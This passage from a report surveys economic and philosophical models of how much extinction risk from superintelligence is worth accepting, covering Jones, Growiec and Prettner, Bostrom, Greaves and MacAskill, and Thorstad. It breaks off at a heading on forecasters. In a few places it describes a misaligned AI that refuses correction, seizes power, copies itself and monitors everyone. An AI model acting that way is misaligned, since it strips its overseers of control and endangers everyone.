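With γ = 2, the formula for well-being is 7 − 1/c. An average American is at 6 today, and no amount of consumption can take anyone above 7, a property economists call bounded utility. Even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better, so a person who would otherwise stay at today's level should refuse it if the chance of dying were more than one in seven. With γ = 3, the ceiling is 6.5 and the highest acceptable risk is one in 13. In slides for a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones explains that people need more years to enjoy what they have rather than a fourth flat-screen television.

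For the same reason, faster growth changes little when γ = 2. If AI brought 30% growth instead of 10%, still at a 1% yearly risk, the rule would have AI run for five years, with a total risk just under 5%. With γ = 1, which economists call log utility, utility has no ceiling, and the same increase in growth would lengthen the run from 40 years to 80 and raise the total risk to 55%.

Whether well-being has a ceiling therefore matters, and the evidence is indirect. Most estimates of γ are above 1, but they come from ordinary choices about money, work and saving, and nobody has shown that the same value applies to choices about risking extinction. The economist Philip Trammell has also questioned whether the ceiling is fixed. Someone with unlimited money today can buy medicines and machines that were not available at any price a thousand years ago, so the ceiling may rise as people invent new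 things. If AI invented many of them, Jones's formula would understate the gain.

### Rich and poor

An extra thousand dollars does more for a poor person than for a rich one, as Jones points out in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?* (2024), an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research. Poorer people could therefore rationally accept more risk. If γ = 2, a year of life is worth 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half as much as the average American. At a 2% yearly risk of extinction, the average American would want the AI shut down immediately, but this person would do best if it ran for more than five years, with a total risk of about 10%.

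The formula can't be used to work out how much risk the very poor would accept. With γ = 2, v(c) becomes negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year, which implies that people that poor would be better off dead. Billions of people live on less, and few of them would agree. The argument about the value of extra money doesn't need this formula, but it works only if the money reaches poor people, and Jones's model assumes the same growth rate for everyone. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (2026), a review of research, includes forecasts in which output grows explosively while the share going to workers collapses. If most of the gains went to people who were already rich, those gains would be worth very little under bounded utility.

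Poor countries also can't take the gamble alone, since extinction would kill everyone. Jones notes that the entrepreneurs who build AI may tolerate more risk than the average person. Someone with log utility would accept the one-in-three gamble in the table, while most people would want to stop after a few years if their γ is nearer 2.

### Patience, and growth without AI

Population size (N) and the discount rate (ρ) don't appear in Jones's stopping rule because N/ρ multiplies both the loss from extinction and the gain from higher consumption, so it cancels. In the earlier gamble with 10^16 future lives, counting future people made the acceptable risk about a million times smaller because a successful launch did nothing for them. In Jones's simple model, a successful launch makes all of them richer, so someone who cares only about the living and someone who cares equally about all generations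 would stop at the same moment.

The cancellation holds only if the economy wouldn't grow without AI. If it would grow anyway, later generations would become rich without the gamble, and AI would only make them rich sooner. Tom Houlden's extension of the model, *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), adds 2% growth in years when AI isn't running and spreads the risk over time. The best running time then falls from 37 years to 15 when γ is close to 1, and it falls to zero when γ is 2 or 3.

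Once there is ordinary growth, patience matters too. With log utility, the stopping rule in Houlden's set-up becomes

v(c) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ,

where g₀ is the ordinary growth rate. With AI growth of 10% and a yearly risk of 1%, the best running time is 15 years at a 4% discount rate and ten years at 2%. At 1% it is zero. A patient society has more to lose from extinction and less reason to hurry towards wealth that is coming anyway.

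Houlden also considers a six-month pause that lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, assuming AI would bring 30% growth. In the best case, with low γ, the pause raises the value of the future by about 3%. In many other cases it does slight harm, because it delays the growth and discounting makes later gains worth less. The safety gain from six months of work is an assumption, and a larger gain could easily reverse the result.

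### Longer lives

Jones's richer model replaces the yearly risk with a single risk at launch, and society either accepts that risk or never builds the technology. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100. With AI, consumption growth is either 10% a year or infinite, and the death rate either stays the same or halves, which raises life expectancy to 200. The table gives the highest extinction risk worth taking in each case.

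| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

With γ at 2 or 3, going from 10% growth to infinite consumption raises the acceptable extinction risk by at most a few percentage points, while halving the death rate raises it by more than 20. Jones explains that longer life is "in the same units" as extinction risk. A person can die of cancer or be killed by AI, and cares about the total chance of dying. Extra years of life also aren't subject to the limit on how much utility consumption can add.

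Faster growth hardly matters once lives are longer. If AI halved the death rate but left growth at 2%, the formula with γ = 2 would still justify an extinction risk of about 26%. So for anyone whose utility is bounded, the case for taking a large risk depends mainly on longer lives, and the earlier doubts about whether superintelligence would end ageing, and whether medicine could do so without it, apply here too.

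Part of the medical gain comes from having more people. Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster, and his planner adds up everyone's well-being. In *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, the blogger harsimony (2024) tries other ways of counting a larger population. If AI raises population growth from 1% to 2% a year, the acceptable risk is 52% when each added person counts fully, but 8% when added people count for less and less as the population rises. A person-affecting view would leave out the added people but still count longer lives for the living.

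Jones also lowers the discount rate, which gives the future more weight. If AI brings infinite consumption but not longer lives, this reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ = 2, and the acceptable risk falls to zero as discounting disappears. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk to 91%. A permanently lower death rate makes the population grow faster permanently, and that outweighs almost everything else when there is hardly any discounting.

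He answers this worry with a different example, in which the same number of people are born every year. Doubling their lifespans then doubles the population, and a total utilitarian who didn't discount the future would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50%, which is still very high but much lower than 91%. He also assumes that without AI people would never learn to live longer.

### A stricter planner

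Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a much more cautious answer in *The Economics of p(doom)*, first circulated in 2025. They ask what risk a benevolent planner would tolerate to raise annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. In their main case, with γ = 1.5 and a 3% discount rate, the planner would refuse an immediate risk of extinction above 0.28%. The limit rises to 45% with log utility and falls to about 0.001% with γ = 2, which is thousands of times lower than Jones's 4.9%.

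Most of the disagreement with Jones comes from the value placed on life. Growiec and Prettner give life zero value at a subsistence level of consumption, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that much. With γ = 1.5, a year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. At $40,000 a year, that would be more than $17 million per year of life. With Jones's figure and everything else unchanged, the limit in Growiec and Prettner's main case would be about 16%.

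The 0.28% is therefore poor evidence of what people would accept, since nobody spends money on their own safety at anything like that rate. The finding that the acceptable risk changes drastically between γ = 1 and γ = 1.5 is more robust. Patience also has opposite effects at these two values. With log utility (γ = 1), lowering the discount rate from 3% to 0.2% raises the acceptable risk from 45% to 88%, because fast growth keeps adding to well-being without limit. With γ = 1.5, the same change lowers the acceptable risk from 0.28% to 0.08%.

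Growiec and Prettner also consider later disasters, in which an AI pursues human goals at first, then goes wrong and refuses to let anyone correct it. In their main case, the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years after AI took control. If the danger kept rising along with consumption, the planner would never build the technology. Jones's models exclude this possibility, since in both, people who survive the gamble are permanently safe from AI.

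### Would growth be that fast?

Jones says that assuming 10% growth gives AI the benefit of the doubt. Growiec and Prettner use a higher figure because they expect machines to replace human thinking throughout the economy. Output could then grow about as fast as computing power has, which they put at 20–30% a year. Machines would also have to take over management and political decisions, because slow human decisions would hold back everything else. If people stay in charge, Growiec and Prettner expect growth to be faster than today's but not explosive, and their scheme includes no risk of extinction from AI.

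The evidence so far doesn't show growth of this kind. Growiec and Prettner wrote in April 2026 that AI's transformative economic effects were yet to come, and they cite estimates of a small to moderate rise in growth from narrower uses of AI. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* calls the projected effect on GDP highly uncertain. Neither finding rules out a sudden acceleration, since the models describe a technology that doesn't exist yet.

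Some researchers accept that AI's capabilities will keep improving quickly but expect its effects to come more slowly. They argue that the pace of those effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. METR also found that AI still does worse on work where success is a matter of judgment, so a company can't hand over a whole job just because AI is excellent at the parts with checkable answers.

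If they are right, *g* could be well below 10% for a long time. If AI doubled growth from 2% to 4%, then in Jones's simple model it would be worth running only if the yearly risk were below about 0.7%. In his richer model, if AI did not lengthen lives, the acceptable risk would fall from 35% to 12% with γ close to 1, and from 4.9% to 2.5% with γ = 2. If AI also halved the death rate, slower growth would make almost no difference, and the acceptable risk with γ = 2 would be 28% instead of 29%. But hospitals and regulators might be just as slow to change as other organisations, which could delay the fall in the death rate.

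The effect on the risk is less clear. A system could become dangerous as soon as it was capable enough, years before most companies had learned to use it. People would then face the risk before they got the growth, and the case for building would be weaker than Jones's ratio suggests. But if slow adoption also kept AI away from weapons, power grids and laboratories, δ would fall along with *g*.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI in an economy built around growth is likely to increase existential risk, along with social and environmental risks. They would prioritize tools that people control over systems that act independently. Jones compares running AI with switching it off and doesn't consider this middle course, which might bring some of the growth at much less risk.

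*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) questions the assumption in work like Jones's that a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. If it might not, δ is lower than the chance of misalignment, as in Bostrom's argument about survivors.

### Dying separately and dying together

Jones's planner sees no difference between a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population. Either way, each person has a 10% chance of dying. He grants that many people feel the two are not equally bad, and that counting the difference could lower the acceptable risk. (Critics raised a similar objection to Bostrom with their example of a massacre.)

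Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, explain one difference between individual deaths and extinction. Births can replace people who die at different times, so a family or a species continues, but if everyone dies together, nobody is left to have children. A purely selfish person faces a yearly risk of *m* + *M*, where *m* is the chance of dying individually and *M* is the chance of human extinction. For a family that cares about its descendants, the risk is roughly *m* + *M* − *b*, where *b* is the birth rate. If births exactly replace individual deaths, only *M* remains.

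Suppose that *m* is 1% a year and *M* is 0.1%. A further percentage point of extinction risk would nearly double the selfish person's discount rate, from 1.1% to 2.1%, and raise the family's elevenfold, from 0.1% to 1.1%. So even someone who gives no special weight to humanity as a whole, but wants great-grandchildren, has a strong reason to treat extinction differently from ordinary deaths.

Growiec and Prettner conclude from this that people who come to believe extinction is likely will discount the future more and so invest less in it, including in preventing extinction. This is plausible for projects whose benefits come only after many dangerous decades. It is less convincing for spending that quickly reduces the danger, since such spending becomes more valuable as the danger grows.

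### What safety would be worth

In a 2025 paper, Jones assumes that AI will be developed and asks how much to spend on reducing the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head in the United States. Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. He claims only that people make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, not that Americans gave up the right amount.

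The right amount to spend on avoiding a risk depends on whether and how much the spending reduces it, as well as on the value of avoiding it. As a baseline, Jones assumes that AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, that the risk arrives after ten years, and that at most half of it is avoidable. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the avoidable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. With γ = 2, the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would leave a risk of 0.67%. The best share is 8.3% if the initial risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%.

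Nobody knows how well safety spending works, so Jones ran ten million simulations with different values for the risk, the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of spending. On average, the best amount to spend on safety was 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about two-thirds of the runs and zero in a third, where the risk was tiny or money could do little about it. In the baseline, spending would stop being worthwhile if it were a fifth as effective. The results therefore support both funding more safety research and finding out what it can achieve.

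In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) puts one per cent of American GDP at more than $310 billion a year. Jones tells Gilson that he can't say exactly what the right number is, but that it is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". One of his ideas is to tax the chips that run AI and spend the revenue on safety research. Companies have little reason to spend this much voluntarily, since each would bear the full cost of its own caution but share the benefit with everyone else. Jones also mentions work by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell, who argue that faster growth could shorten the dangerous period.

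Growiec and Prettner arrive at even larger sums. Even with log utility, where they value a year of life at about 11 years of consumption, their planner would permanently give up as much as 87.5% of all consumption to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. That figure assumes the payment guarantees both safety and 30% growth. No such guarantee is available, so Jones's estimate, which allows for spending that only partly works, is more useful.

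Jones's baseline counts only the remaining lives of people already alive. When he adds the welfare of an equal number of future people, the best share of GDP rises from 15.8% to 29.5%.

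## How do future generations change the calculation?

Jones counted only as many future people as there are people alive today, but if humanity survives, there could be enormously more. Bostrom estimated this number in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), more than two decades before his paper on timing. He advised utilitarians then to put safety far ahead of speed.

### The cost of delay and the cost of failure

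Bostrom estimates how many potential lives are lost for each moment that humanity delays settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own. He assumes it contains 10^13 stars. If advanced machines could use each star's energy to perform 10^42 computing operations a second, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations a second, the supercluster could support 10^38 minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, 10^38 potential lives are lost for each century of delay, or about 10^29 a second. A more cautious estimate counts only biological humans, with ten billion around each star. On that estimate, more than ten trillion potential lives are lost for each second of delay.

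The loss consists of lives that never begin, so it matters most on a total utilitarian view. Bostrom thinks it would also be enormous under other theories that add up welfare across people and don't discount the future.

On this reasoning, preventing existential catastrophe matters more than speed, even though settling space one second sooner would create more happy lives than any charity could hope to save. A catastrophe would destroy nearly all of the future, while a delay would lose only a small part of it, because galaxies last for billions of years and the delays that people can realistically cause or prevent last for years or decades.

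The trade-off takes only a line of algebra. Suppose that a good future would end *L* years from now, that each of its years is equally valuable, and that humanity has a probability *P* of reaching it. A delay of *D* years raises that probability by Δp. The delay is worthwhile if

(P + Δp) × (L − D) > P × L,

which means that *D* must be less than Δp × L/(P + Δp). Since a probability can't be higher than 1, this limit is never less than Δp × L. If *L* is a billion years, cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least ten million years. Bostrom concludes that the utilitarian instruction to maximise expected welfare comes down in practice to "Minimize existential risk!"

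This reasoning gives a very different launch date for superintelligence from his timing model. In the earlier example, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, the best delay for people alive today was 9.4 years. For someone who wants to maximise the expected length of a good future that ends in a billion years, the best delay is about 169 years, when the risk has fallen to one in 100 million. If the future lasts only a million years, the best delay is still about 103 years, so the argument doesn't depend on settling other galaxies. The exact figures mean little, because nobody could measure a risk of one in 100 million and research is unlikely to keep cutting the risk at the same rate for so long. Still, a planner who reasoned this way would delay the launch until almost everyone now alive had died of old age.

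The same planner wouldn't wait for ever. If research got the risk down to 5% and could get it no lower, the planner would launch, because the model assumes that the good future can't begin without superintelligence. On that assumption, a permanent ban would itself be an existential catastrophe, since humanity would lose most of its potential. If people could build an equally good civilisation without superintelligence, only more slowly, they would lose very little by never taking the risk.

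The philosopher Toby Ord has since examined the value of advancing progress in a chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (Greaves, Barrett and Thorstad, 2025), which he describes in a discussion hosted by Tremlett (2025), *Summary thread*. Ord draws the value of humanity at each moment as a curve, and the area under it is the value of the whole future. Advancing progress by a year shifts the curve a year earlier. The gain doesn't grow with the length of the future, whereas the gain from preventing extinction does. If advancing progress also brings the end of humanity a year closer, it does harm, because humanity reaches every milestone sooner but exists for a year less. Anyone arguing for faster AI development therefore needs a reason to think it won't also bring forward whatever might destroy us.

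### The longtermist case

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present choices. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend a more demanding version. They argue that in the most important decisions people face today, any option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and that most of its benefits will come then. They take the far future to start about 100 years from now.

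Their argument starts with estimates of how many people could live in the future.

| Where humanity lives | Biological people only | With digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10^14 | 10^18 |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 10^30 |
| Milky Way | 10^36 | 10^45 |

People disagree about whether AI successors would realise the value of a human future, but that is a separate question, and the number of future people at stake is large even without them. Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate is an expected 10^24 future people. Most of that number comes from unlikely scenarios with enormous populations, so they also run their calculations with 10^14, which assumes that humanity never leaves Earth and lasts about a million years.

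A large future affects the calculation only if present choices can influence it, and the effects of most choices fade or become impossible to predict. Greaves and MacAskill therefore look for "persistent states", conditions that would last for an extremely long time once the world entered them. Extinction is the obvious example, and a world controlled by superintelligence may be another. A misaligned system might seize power, or a dictator might use an obedient one to crush every rival and then hand power to a successor with the same goals. Such a system could copy itself, monitor everyone and run indefinitely, so its original goals could govern civilisation for as long as civilisation lasted.

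In "The Case for Strong Longtermism," Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill compare spending on preventing an AI catastrophe with buying mosquito nets, which saves about one life for every $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They assume that the chance of an AI catastrophe this century is 0.1% and that a billion dollars of careful spending would prevent 1% of those catastrophes. Even with only 10^14 future people, $100 would then do as much good as saving 100 lives. With that many future people, $100 spent on detecting asteroids or preparing for pandemics would do less good than $100 spent on nets.

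Greaves and MacAskill acknowledge that there is no hard quantitative evidence on how much such spending achieves. The nets would win if the chance of catastrophe were 0.001% and a billion dollars removed only 0.001% of that risk. They call that combination unreasonable, but this is a judgment. They also name two other weak points in their case: whether tiny probabilities of vast benefits should guide action at all, and whether we have any idea what will help people in the far future. On the second, they suggest that a longtermist in the Middle Ages might have tried to spread Christianity by force.

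That last objection is less damaging for superintelligence than for most attempts to help distant generations. People a million years from now would be better off living freely than being wiped out or enslaved, and we can know this without predicting what they will want. But we still need to know which policies lower the risk over the next few decades, and even people who fully agree about the value of the future disagree about that. Some think a pause would make a launch safer, while others think it would give the lead to someone more reckless.

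Gustav Alexandrie and Maya Eden, in their contribution to Tremlett's thread, challenge the special priority that longtermists give to preventing extinction. That priority depends on the population recovering after any lesser disaster, and in several standard models of fertility, recovery isn't guaranteed. If a disaster killed a tenth of humanity and the population stayed a tenth smaller forever, there would be a tenth fewer future lives, and preventing the disaster would be a tenth as valuable as preventing extinction. A longtermist who found this argument convincing would worry more about AI disasters that leave most people alive.

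### Person-affecting views and the creation of happy people

Bostrom accepted in 2003 that his conclusion changes if only the living count. On that view, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each person, which he called a large disaster but one on a similar scale to poverty, hunger and disease. He also thought that some people already alive might live to enjoy a settled universe, and that it would be overconfident to put the chance below 1%. They would lose an astronomical amount through extinction, but just as much by dying of old age before the technology arrived. So a person-affecting utilitarian has to balance safety against speed, as Bostrom tries to do in his 2026 models, while a total utilitarian should always choose safety when the two conflict.

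A person-affecting view also makes it hard for people who care about future generations to count harm to them against a launch. A launch would change who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born afterwards would not otherwise have existed. On a narrow person-affecting view, nobody can be worse off because of a choice they owe their existence to. Even people born under a tyranny that superintelligence had made permanent would then have no complaint about the launch. Greaves and MacAskill find this implausible. The same reasoning would remove most of the case for fighting climate change, since most of its victims haven't been born yet and climate policy will affect who is born.

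A wide person-affecting view avoids the difficulty by comparing how well people's lives go in each outcome, whoever those people are. On this view, it is no loss if unborn people never exist, but if they do exist, it matters how well their lives go. Greaves and MacAskill use this to defend longtermism without total utilitarianism. If there would be a large population whether or not a superintelligence was made safer, making it safer would improve those people's lives without changing how many there are. This defence supports preventing tyranny, but it doesn't restore the astronomical weight that total utilitarians give to extinction. Someone with a wide person-affecting view could still accept a substantial risk of extinction to save the living from ageing, provided the risk of a permanent tyranny was very small.

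These views rest on the intuition that nobody has a duty to create happy people. If a couple decide not to have a child who would have been happy, they haven't wronged anyone. But most people also think it would be wrong to create a child certain to live in agony. Anyone who accepts both claims should ignore the happy lives that extinction would prevent, but should count heavily against a launch any risk that it might produce great numbers of suffering minds. Less lopsided views also give suffering extra weight. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) mentions a personal estimate that suffering should count for four to ten times as much as happiness.

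Someone who denies that we have a duty to create people can also think that a future full of happy people would be good, and that this is some reason to protect it. Denying the duty doesn't excuse a reckless launch either, because the people it would kill already exist.

### Discounting the future

A positive discount rate gives the distant future very little weight. At 3% a year, an endless series of equally good years is worth only about 33 undiscounted years. Reducing existential risk by one percentage point then justifies a delay of about four months, compared with ten million years without discounting.

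Discounting affects the launch date just as much. Suppose life after launch would be so much better that the years before it hardly counted. In the 50% example, someone who cared about all future generations but discounted at 3% would launch after about eight years, at a risk of about 22%. That is slightly sooner than Bostrom recommends when considering only people alive today. Including future people makes little difference if they also count for less with each year of delay.

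Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest rate of pure time preference would defeat their argument, but they say that almost all moral philosophers reject any such preference. At a rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter as much as about 21,000 deaths a thousand years from now, even though the people who die then will want to live just as much as people do now. Economists are more divided. In a survey of specialists that Greaves and MacAskill cite, 38% agreed that the rate should be zero.

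Two better reasons to discount future benefits are that later generations may be richer and that there may be nobody left to receive the benefits. Neither reason implies that a person matters less for being born later.

### Special duties to the living

People living now may owe more to each other than to strangers who might live in a million years, much as parents put their own children first and governments are supposed to serve their citizens. Greaves and MacAskill accept that such duties can exist but argue that these duties give way when enough is at stake, as people's ordinary freedoms do in wartime. They add that rich societies could do far more for the future before the sacrifice became unreasonable.

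Greaves and MacAskill's argument works best for the choices they mainly discuss, such as where to give to charity and which career to follow. Delaying superintelligence for a century could be a much greater sacrifice. If Bostrom is right about medicine, billions of people who might have lived for centuries would die. Greaves and MacAskill cite voting and fighting in the Second World War as cases where people should act even though each beneficiary gains very little. They concede that neither case involves giving up a chance to save many identified people.

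In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley object that one prominent longtermist argument would have humanity reduce existential risk even if this required extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They conclude that democratic governments can't use the argument to guide policy. A government could still justify considerable caution about superintelligence on the grounds that it might kill citizens, but would struggle to justify waiting 169 years.

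Special duties to the living may also count against speed, however, because they plausibly include a duty not to expose people to a large risk of death without their agreement. Greaves and MacAskill deny that good long-term consequences would justify atrocities, and a launch that benefited future generations while putting everyone alive at high risk would be hard to defend on their view too.

A compromise may require less sacrifice than the extreme positions suggest. Bostrom has said that the person-affecting view could be one caucus in a "moral parliament", where representatives of different moral theories bargain over what to do. The wait of nearly 20 years in the earlier example would give advocates for future people most of the safety they could hope for, and many living people might accept losing a tenth of their life expectancy in return.

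### Would the future last long enough?

In *High risk, low reward* (2023), David Thorstad argues that the higher the risk of extinction, the shorter the future anyone can expect to save. His objection doesn't require discounting future people or giving priority to the living. It is awkward for longtermists who think the present risk is high. Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six.

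In Thorstad's simplest model, every century of human existence has the same value, *v*, and carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. The chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, the chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. The expected value of the future is therefore

v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + … = v(1 − r)/r.

If existential risk is 20% a century, the future is worth as much as four centuries like this one, compared with 999 if the risk is 0.1% a century.

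Now suppose that somebody removes a fraction *f* of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. Humanity's chance of surviving the century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, which is the value of this century plus everything that can be expected to follow. The gain is

f × r × v/r = f × v.

Eliminating this century's risk is therefore worth one extra century, whether the risk is 20% or 1%. Eliminating a higher risk improves the odds of survival more, but the expected future is also shorter, and the two effects cancel exactly.

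The result can also be stated in terms of *L*, the length of the future, which determines Bostrom's trade-off. With a permanent 20% risk per century, humanity can expect to last about 500 years, so cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of civilisation. To expect a billion years, humanity would need to keep the average risk to about one in ten million per century. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* gives an example of how even very small risks accumulate, in which a risk of only 0.001% per thousand years leaves a less than one in 20,000 chance of lasting a billion years.

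The gamble at the start of the report's argument assumed 10^16 future lives, which made any risk above one in four million unacceptable. Suppose instead that ten billion people are born each century and that a 20% risk of extinction per century continues whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. The expected number of future people then falls to 40 billion, and the highest acceptable risk rises to just under 5%. The limit was one in three when only living people counted, so future people still make a large difference, but they no longer decide the question on their own.

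Thorstad then tries more generous assumptions. If the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, cutting a 20% risk by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value. If value grows with the square of that number, the same cut is worth 4.5 centuries. If the risk is 0.2% instead, cutting it by a tenth is worth 50 centuries under the first assumption and nearly 50,000 under the second. Even an action that cut the risk by a tenth in every future century would be worth only about half a century if the risk started at 20%.

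What would rescue the astronomical stakes is a period of high risk that soon ends. The astronomer Carl Sagan called such a period the "time of perils". If it lasts *N* centuries, and the risk then falls permanently to a much lower level, *s*, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N − 1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first part, the gain during the dangerous period, is always less than one century. The second part, the gain from a better chance of reaching safety, can be very large. The table shows the value, in centuries, of removing a tenth of this century's risk if *r* is 20%.

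| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 |

Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger ends after the weekend, it makes sense to do almost anything to survive until Monday. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

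### Why the danger might pass

Ord answers that humanity is like an adolescent, with great power and little wisdom, and may grow out of its recklessness by becoming more patient, prudent and united. Thorstad replies that nobody has explained how these virtues would reduce the risk enough. A world government would care about only 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population does now, and he thinks the risk would have to fall by a much larger factor.

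Leopold Aschenbrenner gives an economic reason for hope. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so they should spend more on safety, and in his model the risk eventually falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for hope, but he points out that in the model the danger comes from consumption. The dangers that worry most people in this debate, such as misaligned AI and engineered pandemics, come from technology. Safety research can also create new dangers, since a system that can steer asteroids away from Earth can also steer them towards it. Aschenbrenner also assumes that societies spend the right amount on safety, and judging by Jones's figures, they seem far from doing so.

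Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks combined at only about one in 10,000 per century. Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars would be safe from a superintelligence able to take over the Earth. In *Space settlement and the time of perils* (2024), Matthew Rendall criticises Thorstad's treatment of space settlement, but agrees that tackling risks one at a time won't be enough and that humanity needs "a real game-changer".

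Another reply to Thorstad is that nobody knows the danger will continue, and the table's large numbers still count if they are merely possible. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the danger will end after two centuries and the later risk will be 0.01%. That possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth 1.6 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the danger never ends. So Thorstad's argument greatly reduces the value of safety, but it doesn't make that value small unless he can show that a lasting fall in risk is extremely unlikely. He criticizes the arguments for such a fall, but his criticisms don't show that it is that unlikely.

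Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI might end the time of perils by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage every other risk, but he says the question is too complicated for his paper. For superintelligence, this possibility is the most important reply to his argument, and the most likely reason he would be wrong to doubt a lasting fall in risk. A successful launch that cut later risk to 0.01% a century would secure a future worth 9,999 centuries, so each percentage point added to the chance of a successful launch would be worth about 100 centuries.

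But the same assumption also makes waiting dangerous. Suppose the world faces a 20% risk of extinction per century from other causes until launch, and none afterwards. In the example that starts with a 50% launch risk, the best delay for someone concerned with the whole future is about 30 years instead of 169, by which time the launch risk has fallen to about 2%. Longtermists who rely on superintelligence to make the future safe therefore have a strong reason to make the launch safe, but also a reason not to postpone it indefinitely. If Nielsen is right that superintelligence would spread new ways of destroying humanity, a successful launch wouldn't bring lasting safety, and neither conclusion would follow.

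### How good would the surviving future be?

An authority that could keep humanity safe for millions of years could also keep an unjust society in place for that long. MacAskill argues that longtermists have focused too much on whether humanity survives and too little on how good the future would be if it did. He defines Surviving as the probability of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century. Flourishing is the expected quality of the future if that loss is avoided, as a percentage of the best future humanity could feasibly achieve. The expected value of the future is Surviving multiplied by Flourishing.

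In an example close to his own views, MacAskill supposes that humanity has an 80% chance of surviving and that its future, if it survives, would be 10% as good as it could be. The expected value is then 8% of the best feasible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 10%, a gain of two percentage points. Making the future after survival as good as possible, without changing the chance of survival, would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Improving that future from 10% to 12.5% of its potential would do as much good as making survival certain.

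MacAskill defends the 10% figure against the objection that it is too pessimistic. He argues that a world without poverty, war or disease would seem wonderful to most people now but might still fall far short of what is possible. It might also contain a moral catastrophe that its inhabitants failed to recognise, as many past societies did. But the figure is a philosophical judgment, and the comparison between ensuring survival and improving the future depends heavily on it. If the surviving future would be 90% as good as possible and the chance of survival were still 80%, making survival certain would be worth more than twice as much as perfecting the future.

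MacAskill accepts that it is much less clear how to improve the future than how to protect it, and he calls this the strongest argument against his position. He therefore treats improving the future as about as important as protecting it, and doesn't claim that it is more important. His proposals include preventing anyone from using AI to become an autocrat, slowing AI progress when it is fastest, giving AI systems good values as well as making them correctable, and deciding in advance what rights digital minds should have. He would aim for what he calls "viatopia" rather than a particular utopia. In viatopia, existential risk is very low, people with different moral views can flourish, and society makes its major decisions through careful reflection.

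MacAskill's framework makes it much harder to judge a launch by its extinction risk alone. Suppose one developer could launch with a 90% chance of survival and a future 10% as good as the best possible one, while another offered an 80% chance of survival and a future 13% as good. The second launch has the higher expected value, at 10.4% against 9%, though it is twice as likely to end in catastrophe. This conclusion is dangerous in a race because every competitor can believe that its own victory would make the future a few points better. Nobody can check that belief, whereas safety research can at least try to measure the extra risk of death. MacAskill doesn't ask anyone to maximise value by any means, and he says special obligations to the living generally favour work on survival.

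MacAskill's argument gives a reason for delay that Bostrom's timing models leave out. In those models, a pause is useful only if it makes the launch less likely to kill people. For MacAskill, even a pause that did nothing for technical safety could be very valuable if people used it to agree on who would control the system and how later generations could change course. A pause could also do great harm if it gave a would-be autocrat time to catch up.

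## Can a small chance of an extreme outcome settle the matter?

Every model so far requires a probability that superintelligence ends in catastrophe, and most of the modellers assumed one to see what would follow. Others have tried to estimate it, and their estimates range from well under 1% to near certainty, partly because they are answering different questions.

### What the forecasters say

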